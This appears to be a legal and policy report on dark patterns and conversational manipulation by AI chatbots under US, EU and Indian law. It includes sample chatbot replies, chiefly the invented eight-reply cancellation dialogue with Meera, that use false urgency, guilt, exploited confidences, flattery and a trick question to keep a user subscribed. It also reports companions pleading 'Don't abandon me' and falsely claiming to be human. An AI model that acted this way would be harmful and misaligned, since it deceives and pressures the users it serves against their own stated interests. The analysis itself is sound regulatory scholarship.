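# Manipulation by AI Chatbots in Conversation and the Law on Dark Patterns

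## What is a dark pattern, and when is one illegal?

A dark pattern is a design that leads users to make a choice they would not otherwise make, by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. European Union texts also use the term "deceptive design". The usual examples come from websites and apps, such as a pre-ticked box that adds an extra purchase, or a cancel button that is hard to find. Regulators in the United States and the EU have pursued companies over such designs for years, mostly under consumer-protection laws that predate the term. AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which run on large language models) can now apply similar pressure in ordinary sentences generated for each user. Most of the laws that could apply to those sentences do not mention dark patterns, so whether a sentence is illegal depends on what each law prohibits.

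### Where the term came from

Harry Brignull (2010), a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in *Dark Patterns*, a blog post asking other designers for examples he could use in a talk. Designers already had a word, antipattern, for bad design that results from laziness or error. Brignull wanted one for design made carefully, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing things. He left out plain scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot, and focused on respectable companies.

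One of his examples was a budget airline that adds insurance to the customer's basket unasked. A pre-ticked box works the same way, since customers who do nothing end up buying. Another example was a mailing list that people can't leave without entering a long-forgotten password. Hiding the cancel button is a similar tactic. Lesley Fair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, described an elaborate case in a 2022 article for the National Association of Attorneys General. A children's learning site promised "Easy Cancellation". According to the FTC's complaint, the company rejected cancellations by phone, email and contact form, and instead made parents click through six to nine screens. The first screen did not contain the word "cancellation", and every screen had links leading out of the process.

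Brignull's list also included an example that didn't involve software, in which supermarkets sell goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices. Official definitions mostly leave out such cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes dark patterns in *Dark commercial patterns* as "digital practices typically found in online user interfaces". The European Commission, the EU's executive, used similar terms in a review of consumer law that the law firm Freshfields quotes. It described dark patterns as practices that traders build into the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface, or into the architecture of the system behind it.

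A design can fit all of these definitions and still be legal, and a company can break the law with a trick that designers haven't named. Designers and lawyers also use some terms differently. Brignull warns in *A primer on design industry terminology* that "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in US federal law, so American lawyers would use the phrase "deceptive pattern" very cautiously.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

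Suppose a heating salesman wants a householder to replace her furnace. If he shows her, with figures she can check, that a new one would burn a third less gas, he is persuading her. If he falsely tells her that the old furnace leaks carbon monoxide, he is deceiving her. If he takes the furnace apart on the pretext of an inspection and refuses to put it back together until she signs, he is coercing her. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness cited a company whose servicemen did this to people's home furnaces.

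A fourth possibility is that the salesman learns that the householder's husband died in the spring, and tells her that her husband would have hated to think of her in a cold house. The remark contains no checkable falsehood, and she remains free to refuse. But it plays on her grief without giving her a reason to buy a furnace.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer one well-known way to sort these cases. On their account, persuaders offer reasons and coercers remove the acceptable alternatives, but in both cases the target can see what is going on. Manipulation is hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making without that person's awareness. Deception is one form of manipulation, because it plants false beliefs that the victim does not recognise as false. The account has the advantage of locating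 the wrong in what happens to the person's decision, so the householder has a complaint even if the new furnace is a good one.

The three philosophers' definition is too narrow because it requires the influence to be hidden. The widow may see what the salesman is doing and give in anyway, and a customer who agrees at the fifth request just to end the conversation knows why she agreed. A definition for chatbots needs to include these cases. This report therefore defines conversational manipulation as influence through a chatbot's words that works by deceiving users, exploiting a weakness or wearing them down, rather than by giving them reasons. This definition keeps the philosophers' idea of an exploited weakness but doesn't require that the victim fail to notice.

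### How an AI assistant comes to say what it says

The model behind an AI assistant generates each reply during the conversation, a fragment of a word at a time, choosing among the fragments likely to come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, which enables it to imitate almost any speaker, honest or dishonest. They then collect ratings, typically by having people pick the better of two answers, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so this stage can teach the model sycophancy, a tendency to put flattering users or agreeing with them ahead of accuracy. A company that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally do not see, which might set the assistant's tone or tell it to mention the premium plan. Many assistants also keep notes on earlier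 chats, so something a user confided about a divorce in March can affect a reply in June. The company's commercial aims, such as subscriptions, advertising, time spent in the app or commission on sales, influence its choices at each of these stages.

A company can pressure users deliberately, for example with a line in the system prompt telling the assistant to make two counter-offers before it processes a cancellation. It can also do so unintentionally, by rewarding whatever replies keep people talking and ending up with an assistant that makes them feel guilty for leaving. A 2023 blog post by FTC staff covered both cases, expressing concern about firms using generative AI to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, housing and work. The post described many chatbots as "effectively built to persuade". They answer confidently even when the answer is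 fiction, people tend to trust machines as neutral, and a chatbot that uses "I" and emojis can seem to be on the user's side. The staff also foresaw ads inside the answers, and wrote that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering a response.

### The American tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. Deception and unfairness are separate violations with separate elements, and the FTC has to prove only one of the two violations.

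In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) says there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Spoken and written claims both qualify. The FTC does not have to show that the claim misled anyone, and it judges the whole course of dealing, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate small print does not necessarily correct a false headline, and a seller who uses deception to make contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

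The claim must also be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. In the FTC's example, a baker who sells Danish pastry is not liable just because a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the test is whether the claim is likely to mislead a reasonable member of that group. If reasonable people could understand a statement in two ways, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false meaning.

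Finally, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct regarding a product. This is often easy to prove because the FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if the seller knew it was false. The FTC also treats materiality and injury as the same thing, so it doesn't have to prove harm separately.

Under the 1983 statement, the FTC generally does not act against obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, or against honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. It can act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, or one that misrepresents the speaker's qualifications. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that tells a customer "I love this one", because the chatbot has no settled opinion to be honest about.

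The law on deception leaves a large gap because it covers only misleading practices, and the salesman's remark to the widow may not mislead her about anything. The FTC can instead treat pressure without falsehood as an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress later wrote this test into the statute in the form the FTC had given it in 1980.

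Each of these elements limits which practices count as unfair. Substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to a large number of people can be enough, but under the 1980 statement emotional impact ordinarily is not. In a footnote, the FTC allows that emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and compares this to a law against debt collectors making harassing calls late at night. The agency expects people to be able to avoid injury by shopping around, but it acts against seller behaviour that "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. A company can also argue that a feature's benefits outweigh the injury it causes.

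The same statement lists "undue influence" over highly susceptible buyers among the obstacles, such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. This seems close to manipulation in conversation, but the FTC added that undue influence is hard to define, so it uses this power only against substantial, coercion-like practices that cause significant injury. The 2023 blog post went further, saying that manipulation could be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their own intended goals. But a staff blog post does not change the elements, so an FTC lawyer who relied on it would still have to prove a substantial injury.

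A third American law is much narrower and easier to apply. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010, covers online sales with a "negative option", an arrangement in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. Free trials that turn into subscriptions are the standard case. As Fair summarises it for the National Association of Attorneys General, the seller must do three things:

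1. disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before taking billing information;
2. obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging;
3. provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

Nobody has to prove that the seller misled anyone. The FTC said that the learning site with the nine screens broke the third rule and that the same conduct was unfair under Section 5.

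### The European test

The main EU law is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005). Member states must enact a directive's rules in their national law, so a French authority, for example, enforces the French version. The UCPD covers "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, whether before, during or after the sale. In the EU's consolidated text of September 2026, the definition of a product includes digital services, and the other definitions used here are unchanged.

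The prohibitions come in three layers of decreasing precision. An enforcer would normally start with the most precise.

The blacklist in the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) is an annex of more than thirty practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, without proof of their effect. According to the directive's preamble as first adopted, the list exists to provide legal certainty, and these are the only practices an enforcer can condemn without examining the individual case.

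If nothing on the blacklist fits, the enforcer can try to show that the practice is misleading or aggressive. A misleading action gives false information about matters such as price, availability, the need for a repair or the trader's motives, or deceives consumers about them through its overall presentation, even if every fact is correct. A trader also misleads by omitting information the consumer needs, or by not revealing a commercial purpose that is unclear from the context. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider factors such as persistence, abusive language,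 obstacles to ending a contract, and the trader's knowing exploitation of a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

The heating salesman who brings up the dead husband is much closer to that last factor than to anything in the FTC's definition of deception. For conversational manipulation, the most important difference between the two systems is probably that European law has a category made for pressure, which requires neither a falsehood nor a financial loss. But the person applying the pressure must hold some position of power, and it is debatable whether a chatbot gives its owner one.

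The last layer is the general clause, which covers practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. Such a practice is unfair if it both falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of an honest trader in that field.

Apart from the blacklist, all of this depends on whether the trader's practice affects a transactional decision, meaning a consumer's decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Deciding to do nothing counts, so a subscriber who gives up trying to cancel has taken a transactional decision. The same idea separates manipulation from ordinary salesmanship. According to the preamble,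 traders may still influence people through incentives, brand differentiation and legitimate product placement, as long as they do so "without impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision".

National authorities can stop an unfair practice without proving that the trader intended it or was negligent. The law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the Commission takes the same view of dark patterns in its guidance. So a company could not defend itself merely by showing that its chatbot became manipulative through training. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

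Judges assess a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They decide how this person would typically react, and they don't need a survey to do so. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, judges consider the average member of that group instead. The Commission's guidance, as summarised by Wiggin, treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", which suggests that an ordinary adult might be vulnerable for a week after a bereavement. However, the directive refers to groups with lasting traits, and a court would not have to follow the guidance.

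*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes a dispute in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how rational the average consumer is. An Italian bank offered borrowers optional insurance, unrelated to the loan, when they signed for the loan. The Italian competition authority found that many borrowers thought the two came as one package, and it fined the bank 4.7 million euros for an aggressive practice. The bank appealed and the case reached the Court, which ruled in November 2024 that the average consumer can suffer from cognitive biases. But an enforcer must still properly establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation". Hinrichs and De Hert consider that a rather high threshold, and it will be even harder to meet where each customer has had a different conversation.

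### A fake countdown timer under both systems

An online shop offers a jacket at 40% off beside a countdown timer that reads "offer ends in 10:00". The timer restarts when it reaches zero, and the discount is still there a week later.

This is clearly deception in the United States. The clock and its caption amount to a false claim that the discount is about to end. A reasonable shopper can't see the shop's plans and has no particular reason to doubt the claim. The claim is express, it concerns price, and the shop knew it was untrue, so the FTC can presume that it is material, and no customer has to testify. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary of an FTC workshop on dark patterns, panellists used a baseless countdown timer as their example of the "deceptive" type.

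Unfairness would be harder to prove. The fake clock has no benefit, and shoppers cannot easily avoid a trick they cannot detect. But the FTC would also have to show substantial injury, and somebody who hurriedly bought a jacket worth its price may not have lost much, so the agency would have to add up small losses across many customers. ROSCA does not apply to a single purchase. If the shop were selling a monthly clothing box, ROSCA's duties on disclosure, consent and cancellation would apply with or without the clock.

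In the EU, the timer is on the blacklist, which forbids traders to state falsely that a product or an offer will be available only for a very limited time, to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of time to think. An authority has to show that the statement was false and had that purpose, and a countdown clock has hardly any other purpose. It does not have to show that the timer was likely to affect the average consumer's transactional decision. National courts and authorities can also require the shop to produce evidence for its claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the shop does not provide it. If the clock ran for three weeks, that might not count as "very limited", and the authority would have to use the rule against misleading actions and also prove the likely effect on shoppers.

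Dark patterns are still common enough to concern regulators, even where the law is clear. Anderson and Johnson (2023), in *Dark Patterns A European Regulatory Perspective*, report that consumer authorities checked 399 retail websites for a few patterns, including fake timers, and found manipulative practices on nearly 40% of the sites.

The case is far harder if the discount really does end in ten minutes. In the United States, the offer is then not deceptive unless something else about it misleads, so the FTC must rely on unfairness, which requires substantial injury. In the EU, the blacklist entry no longer applies, and the authority must show undue influence or a breach of professional diligence, along with the distorted decision that *Compass Banca* requires it to establish. The Commission evidently sees a gap here. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, its consultation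 on a new consumer law covers pressure through urgency claims even when the time limit is genuine. In both systems, a case is much easier to prove when it rests on a false claim, and conversational manipulation often involves no false claim.

### Conduct in any medium, or the design of an interface

The analysis changes very little if, instead of a clock, an AI assistant on the shop's website falsely tells the customer that the price will go up in ten minutes. The FTC's deception standard covers both written and oral claims, and the blacklist entry covers a false statement whether it appears on a clock, in an email or in a chat window. Section 5 and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive both apply to conduct in any medium. Their drafters had shops, newspapers and doorstep salesmen in mind, which is why so many of the old cases involve people talking.

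Other laws, most of them written after Brignull's term had caught on, prohibit certain designs of an online interface, the legal term for the website, app or other software a user deals with a business through. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. Under a law of this type, a regulator must first show that a sentence a model wrote for one user, and may never write again, is part of an interface's design. Under Section 5 or the directive, the regulator doesn't have to show this, but must prove that the words misled the customer or put unlawful pressure on them.

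## Which dark-pattern categories fit manipulation in conversation?

An enforcer with a list of named practices can check a company's conduct against it first, and turn to the broad tests only if nothing fits. India has such a list, which uses much of the designers' vocabulary. In November 2023 its consumer regulator, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, issued the *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023*, which define thirteen patterns and forbid platforms, advertisers and sellers from using any of them. The illustrations come almost entirely from websites and apps, but several of the definitions would apply equally to a telephone salesman.

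The guidelines also define a dark pattern in general terms, as a practice or deceptive design "using user interface or user experience interactions" and designed to trick users into something they did not originally want to do. A conversation with an assistant is presumably a user experience interaction, but it is odd to call a sentence "designed" when a model composed it on the spot. Clause 5 could avoid this problem, because anyone who engages in a practice listed in the annex counts as engaging in a dark pattern. But the annex opens by describing its contents as "only guidance". Under the guidelines, the Authority makes the final decision on ambiguities like this one and can add patterns to the list.

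### False urgency, confirmshaming and nagging

False urgency means falsely stating or implying urgency or scarcity to mislead a user into an immediate purchase or an immediate action that may lead to one. This definition doesn't require a visual interface. A hotel clerk could say one of the Authority's illustrations aloud: "Only 2 rooms left! 30 others are looking at this right now". A travel assistant might write "I'd take this one now, a lot of people are looking at it" when it has no information about anyone else's searches.

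Somebody programmed the countdown clock on the jacket website, but a language model can invent the thirty rival customers because its training data contains many hotel sites that mention them. The words "so as to mislead" suggest a purpose, which the company may not have had in the chatbot's case. The definition also covers only purchases, so it would not apply to an assistant that urges a user to upload her medical records tonight by falsely claiming that the upload page is about to close, unless the upload might lead to a sale.

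Confirmshaming, wording that makes a user feel guilty or foolish for declining, fits conversation better. The Indian definition covers "a phrase, video, audio or any other means" that creates fear, shame, ridicule or guilt and so nudges the user into buying something or continuing a subscription. The company's main purpose must be commercial gain, but it need not say anything false. The Authority's illustrations use wording in the user's own voice, such as "I will stay unsecured" for a customer who declines flight insurance. The definition also covers a chatbot that reproaches the user directly, for example by saying "I thought you were serious about running that marathon."

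Its main limit is that it requires the user to buy something or keep up a subscription. An AI companion is a chatbot presented as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. If one makes a user of its free version feel guilty about going to bed, the guilt leads to neither result, but the company may still earn advertising money from the extra half-hour the user stays.

Nagging is harder to apply to conversation. The definition requires repeated and persistent interactions that disrupt and annoy the user, aim at a transaction and a commercial gain, and lack the user's specific permission. Requests count as interactions, so a chatbot's words can qualify. But the examples given are websites that repeatedly ask people to download an app or accept notifications, and such a pop-up interrupts the user's access to the page. A cooking assistant that ends each recipe with a plug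 for the paid meal planner has already supplied the recipe, so it is less obvious that the plug disrupts anything.

A model also rarely repeats a request in the same words. It might promote the planner on Monday as a way to save time, on Tuesday as a way to save money, and on Thursday as ideal for someone with the user's nut allergy. These can sensibly be read as one request in different wording, but the guidelines have no test for this and set no number of repetitions. The case is much stronger if the user has written "please stop suggesting the planner", because nobody can then argue that she gave permission.

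### Obstruction, hidden advertising, trick wording and forced action

Among designers, "obstruction" means making a task harder than it needs to be. The Indian list has no pattern of that name, but its "subscription trap" covers the most important case, in which a company makes cancellation impossible, complex or lengthy, hides the option, or gives confusing instructions. An assistant can do all of this in words, by asking for reasons, offering alternatives and saying it needs to check something. The pattern called "interface interference", by contrast, is almost entirely visual. The illustrations include a pale "No" button and a cross that opens another advertisement instead of closing the first. Chatbot companies can still use this pattern in their products' buttons, but it has nothing to do with what the model writes.

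The definition of a disguised advertisement is partly written for screens. It describes advertisements that look like other content and "blend in with the rest of an interface" to trick customers into clicking on them. If an assistant recommends a brand of running shoe because the maker has paid for the mention, the advertisement blends into the conversation, but there may be nothing to click. An explanatory note extends the category to misleading advertisements generally, so it can still cover such a recommendation.

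The Indian "trick question" category covers the deliberate use of confusing or vague wording, such as double negatives, to misdirect the user. A chatbot could ask, "Would you like me not to stop your renewal?" The user has some protection in conversation because she can ask what the question means. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) considers how conversational agents may counteract manipulative design as well as add to it, and this seems a plausible example. But conversation also makes a new trick possible, because an assistant has to interpret the user's reply, while a website just records which button she pressed. The assistant might treat a weary "okay, fine" as acceptance of the offer in its previous message. The word "deliberate" would then be a serious obstacle for an enforcer, who would need to show that the company meant the assistant to misread people.

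Forced action means making users buy something extra, sign up for an unrelated service or hand over personal information before they can get what they came for. An assistant that refuses to book a table until the user shares her contacts list fits this definition exactly. But the force comes from the company's control over the booking, and the model's wording hardly matters, so the demand is only a request if the user can quickly book the same table on the website.

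### Sales talk on the EU blacklist

The EU's blacklist is older than the term "dark pattern", and many of its entries concern what salespeople say. The original 2005 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 31 practices, 23 misleading and eight aggressive. Later additions have brought the total to 35, according to EU Monitor.

The entry on false time limits, which covers fake countdown clocks, begins with the words "Falsely stating", so it also clearly covers a deadline that a chatbot invents.

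Two blacklist entries concern sellers who pressure consumers in person. One forbids a trader to create the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they have agreed to a contract. The other forbids visits to a consumer's home that ignore a request to leave or not to return. A chatbot that keeps talking after the user has said goodbye is only analogous to these practices, because a chat window is not premises and an app on a phone is not a personal visit. A court would have good reason to read the entries narrowly, since the blacklist applies without proof of effect.

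The entry on persistent and unwanted solicitations "by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media" is more promising. A chat service is probably a remote medium, and an app that sends a lapsed user a string of messages from her AI companion looks much like a salesman who keeps phoning. The entry applies less clearly when the user started the conversation and the offers came with the answers. But a customer who phones a company to cancel and hears the same offer five times has also received persistent solicitations by telephone.

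The most interesting entry for chatbots forbids a trader to tell consumers explicitly that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. A salesman breaks the rule even if his manager really is about to dismiss him. The EU banned this appeal to guilt five years before Brignull coined the term "dark patterns". The chatbot equivalent would be "If you leave, they'll switch me off." Read literally, the entry doesn't cover this, because it concerns the trader's livelihood and a chatbot has none. But a chatbot that mentions the small team of programmers who depend on subscriptions comes very close to the forbidden statement.

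The prohibited misleading practices also include traders falsely presenting themselves as consumers or giving the impression that they are acting outside their trade. A mattress shop's assistant that writes "I've slept on this one for two years and my back has never been better" is posing as a satisfied customer. No pattern on the Indian list describes this as directly.

### A cancellation in eight replies

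Suppose Meera pays 500 rupees a month for a language app and wants to cancel. The account page has no cancel button and sends her to the assistant. She asks it to cancel, explains when asked that she rarely opens the app, and refuses everything it then offers. The table gives the assistant's eight replies and the category, if any, that each one fits. The half-price deal in the third reply is in fact available on any day to anyone who tries to leave. The example is invented and no regulator has ruled on it, so the classifications are this report's own.

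| Reply | What the assistant writes | Indian guidelines | EU blacklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Of course. Can I ask what hasn't been working?" | None | None |
| 2 | "That's very self-aware. You have a better ear than almost anyone I practise with." | None | None |
| 3 | "I can halve the price for three months, but only if you accept before this chat ends." | False urgency | False time limit |
| 4 | "In March you said you wanted to speak Tamil with your grandmother while you still could. Are you giving up on that?" | Confirmshaming | None |
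| 5 | "How about a two-month pause instead? It restarts by itself." | Nagging, arguably | Persistent solicitation, arguably |
| 6 | "I've loved our evenings. You've been my favourite person to talk to." | None | None |
| 7 | "We're a tiny team, and people here will lose their jobs if members like you leave." | Confirmshaming | Seller's livelihood, arguably |
| 8 | "Shall I not go ahead with stopping your renewal?" | Trick question, if deliberate | None |

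Meera types "yes" to the last question, and the assistant confirms that her plan will continue.

Several of the labels depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. Suggesting a pause is helpful when someone has just asked to cancel, and the fifth reply might count as nagging only because Meera has already turned down the discount. The seventh reply fits the EU entry only if refusing to renew counts as refusing to buy. The sixth contains no reproach, so it is not obviously confirmshaming, although an Indian enforcer could argue that it creates guilt in a person trying to leave.

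The fourth reply would probably trouble Meera most, and the EU blacklist does not cover it. An EU authority would have to use the general test for aggressive practices, under which exploiting a misfortune is a factor. EU Monitor gives a death or a serious illness as examples of misfortune, so a grandmother's old age alone might not qualify.

Together, the eight replies look like a subscription trap, because they are lengthy, the final question is confusing, and Meera is still paying at the end. But suppose the company's lawyers remove replies 3, 4, 7 and 8 and make the assistant cancel the plan after the remaining four. Meera then gets a question, a compliment, the offer of a pause and a fond farewell. The pause is now the first offer, so it isn't nagging, and four short replies are hardly lengthy compared with the nine screens at the children's learning site. No named pattern now clearly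 applies. Meera may still feel that she is letting somebody down, and some customers in her position will accept the pause because of that feeling.

### What the lists leave out

Affection is the clearest gap in the dark-pattern categories. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. It draws on interviews and diaries from people who consider themselves in a romantic relationship with an AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI personas. It treats confirmshaming as an early example of such a design. Its seven categories are a starting set, and it does not measure how common each one is, so it is best read as evidence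 that these patterns occur.

One category is soliciting care. An interviewee's AI companion would write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. Sometimes the interviewee comforted it. At other times they pressed the button for a different reply and then felt bad, as if they had erased what the companion had said. Most of the legal categories do not fit this case. The companion did not ask for money, and deception would be hard to prove because the appeal worked even though the interviewee knew the companion was software.

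A chatbot can also lead users to pay indirectly. Some users told Hiniker and colleagues that their chatbots started arguments, for instance by accusing them of not really loving the chatbot. One explained that arguing used up the free conversation limit very quickly, "and then you have to pay". The chatbot does not have to mention the paid plan during such an argument, so a list of bad sales pitches will miss it.

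Claims to be human are also missing from the Indian list, but this matters less. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, whose taxonomy comes below, cite a news report of a Meta chatbot that repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. Its claim to be a real woman was a false statement about an important fact, so a general ban on deception can cover it if the other elements are present. The EU entry on posing as a consumer would cover a chatbot that claims to be a fellow customer. It would not cover one that claims to be Anna from the support team, because a real support agent would also be acting for the trader.

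The use of remembered confidences is a more serious gap. The named patterns cover what a company does to the user, regardless of how it knew what would work. Meera mentioned her grandmother in a language lesson, where it was useful for the assistant to know, and the assistant later used the same fact to pressure her when she tried to leave. The fourth reply meets the Indian definition of confirmshaming because it uses guilt, and it would still do so if the assistant had only guessed about the grandmother. A gentler use of the memory, such as "Your grandmother will be so pleased when you ring her next month", would probably not be covered.

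Pressure can also build up over many turns. Nagging and the subscription trap both allow for this, but nagging requires annoyance and the trap requires an attempt to cancel. Hiniker and colleagues found that general-purpose assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT often affirm the user's question, answer it, and then propose something further. For example, the chatbots offered more ways to cook potatoes and visual summaries of information they had already given. Each offer is harmless and many are useful. A user who accepts twenty of them has spent an unplanned evening with the chatbot, but she was never annoyed, so the nagging category does not apply.

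Sycophancy raises a different problem. Hiniker and colleagues report the case of a woman who told her AI boyfriend that she gave up easily. It replied that giving up was a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see the habit as a strength. The reply might be bad advice or a kind thought, and a transcript alone can't show which. Users also enjoy much of the sycophancy they receive, though one complained to ChatGPT about being seduced into thinking of resubscribing. That complaint suggests that flattery can sell subscriptions, but the sale may come weeks after the flattery.

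The legal definition of sycophancy would therefore have to be narrower than the everyday meaning. If a user describes a weak business plan and the assistant agrees that it is sound and sells her the business package, the assistant has made a misleading claim connected to a purchase, which existing law can address. If the assistant only tells her that her questions are excellent, it is hard to see how a regulator could forbid that without also forbidding ordinary politeness.

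### Attempts at a better list

Researchers have proposed new categories to fill these gaps. The most extensive set is in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights nonprofit, published in May. The researchers reviewed taxonomies of dark patterns from several technologies, kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. Their list has 37 patterns in five groups. The numbers below count paired names separately.

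| Group | Patterns | An example from the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation (9) | Default sharing, disguised data collection, privacy zuckering, just between you and us, personal information public, coercion, safety blackmail, address book leeching, difficult to delete | A chatbot promises that a secret is safe with it |
| Informationally misleading design (8) | Unrealistic product presentation, obviously faking capabilities, misrepresenting, impersonation, hallucinations, selective framing, reduced friction, bad defaults | A chatbot states that it does not hallucinate, meaning that it never confidently makes things up |
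| User autonomy compromised for engagement (4) | Auto-play, infinite scroll, variable rewards, gamification | An answer ends with a teaser for the next one |
| False social and emotional connection (7) | Cuteness of companions, playacting, sycophancy, agents playing on emotions, confirm-shaming, emotional manipulation through hyper-personalization, targeting users when vulnerable | A chatbot discusses what it liked about a film it "watched" |
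| Incentivized and coercive monetization (9) | Pressured selling, fake social proof, free experience underpowered, teasers, bait and switch, sneaky purchase, disguised ads, price comparison prevention, payment to avoid negative consequences | A chatbot recommends products without labelling sponsored ones |

The group on social and emotional connection covers most of what the Indian list lacks. "Playacting" covers simulated feelings and memories, and the pattern on hyper-personalization covers the use of things a user has confided earlier. Its example is a chatbot that refers to a user's past expressions of loneliness to keep her talking. These labels cover the second, fourth and sixth replies to Meera.

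Many of the other patterns have little to do with dialogue. Bad defaults and address book leeching, the harvesting of a user's contacts, are the same in a chatbot as in any other app. The taxonomy also includes practices that companies may not use. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet observed a chatbot demanding payment to avoid a loss such as the deletion of its memories. Some examples come from the researchers' own prompts, and another tester might not be able to reproduce them.

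A few labels seem too broad to be of much use to a regulator. "Privacy zuckering", named after Facebook's founder, means getting people to share more than they intended. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular style of room, and they asked for the room's dimensions and the user's budget, as a competent shop assistant would. The Meta AI example is much better. When a tester offered to tell it a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although companies' staff may read such chats. That reply is a false promise, which doesn't need a new legal term.

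Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories differ from legal ones. They include patterns that nobody intended, and they explain that design researchers care about cumulative psychological harm, whereas consumer law mostly concerns practices that induce people to hand over money, data or something else of value. They also accept that many patterns are harmless alone, and even welcome to some users, and become worrying in combination. But they think companies should avoid a few patterns entirely, including playing on emotions and targeting vulnerable users.

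Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that dark patterns in large language models (LLMs) work through tone, emotional framing and social cues, rather than through visual layout as traditional ones do. Users react to what looks like a conversational partner, and their trust and consent develop turn by turn. The researchers define these patterns as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Drawing on earlier research and reported AI incidents, they sort the patterns into five categories and eleven subcategories, which they later tried out on 34 participants.

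On their account, filters for harmful content do not solve the problem because a chatbot can steer someone while writing only accurate and polite sentences. Analyzing replies one at a time also works poorly because, they write, multi-turn dialogue and memory "let small nudges build up over time".

But confirmshaming and trick questions were always made of words, and the Authority's examples of false urgency are sentences. Shi and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast between layout and language when they say that earlier work dealt exclusively with visual and structural elements. A language model differs from these older patterns because it can respond to the user. The label "I will stay unsecured" is the same for every customer, even one who hesitates, whereas an assistant can notice that money didn't persuade Meera and bring up her grandmother instead.

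A good argument also leads people to beliefs they might not otherwise adopt, so only the words "manipulative or deceptive" separate manipulation from persuasion in this definition, and those are the words that needed defining. Shi and colleagues give a more practical criterion elsewhere in the paper, which is whether the model predictably shifts users away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests. Cancellation is an easy case under this criterion because Meera has stated what she wants. The criterion is harder to apply when a lonely man asks his AI companion to say it loves him and it does. He has also stated what he wants, so an observer can call this manipulation only by deciding that his real interests differ from what he asked for.

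### Whether new labels are necessary

There is a reasonable case for leaving the lists as they are. The Indian government regards the thirteen patterns as examples of conduct that was already illegal. In December 2023, Ashwini Kumar Choubey, a minister of state for consumer affairs, told parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, that such practices are unfair trade practices under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. The guidelines' general definition fits this view, since it covers only practices that amount to a misleading advertisement, an unfair trade practice or a violation of consumer rights.

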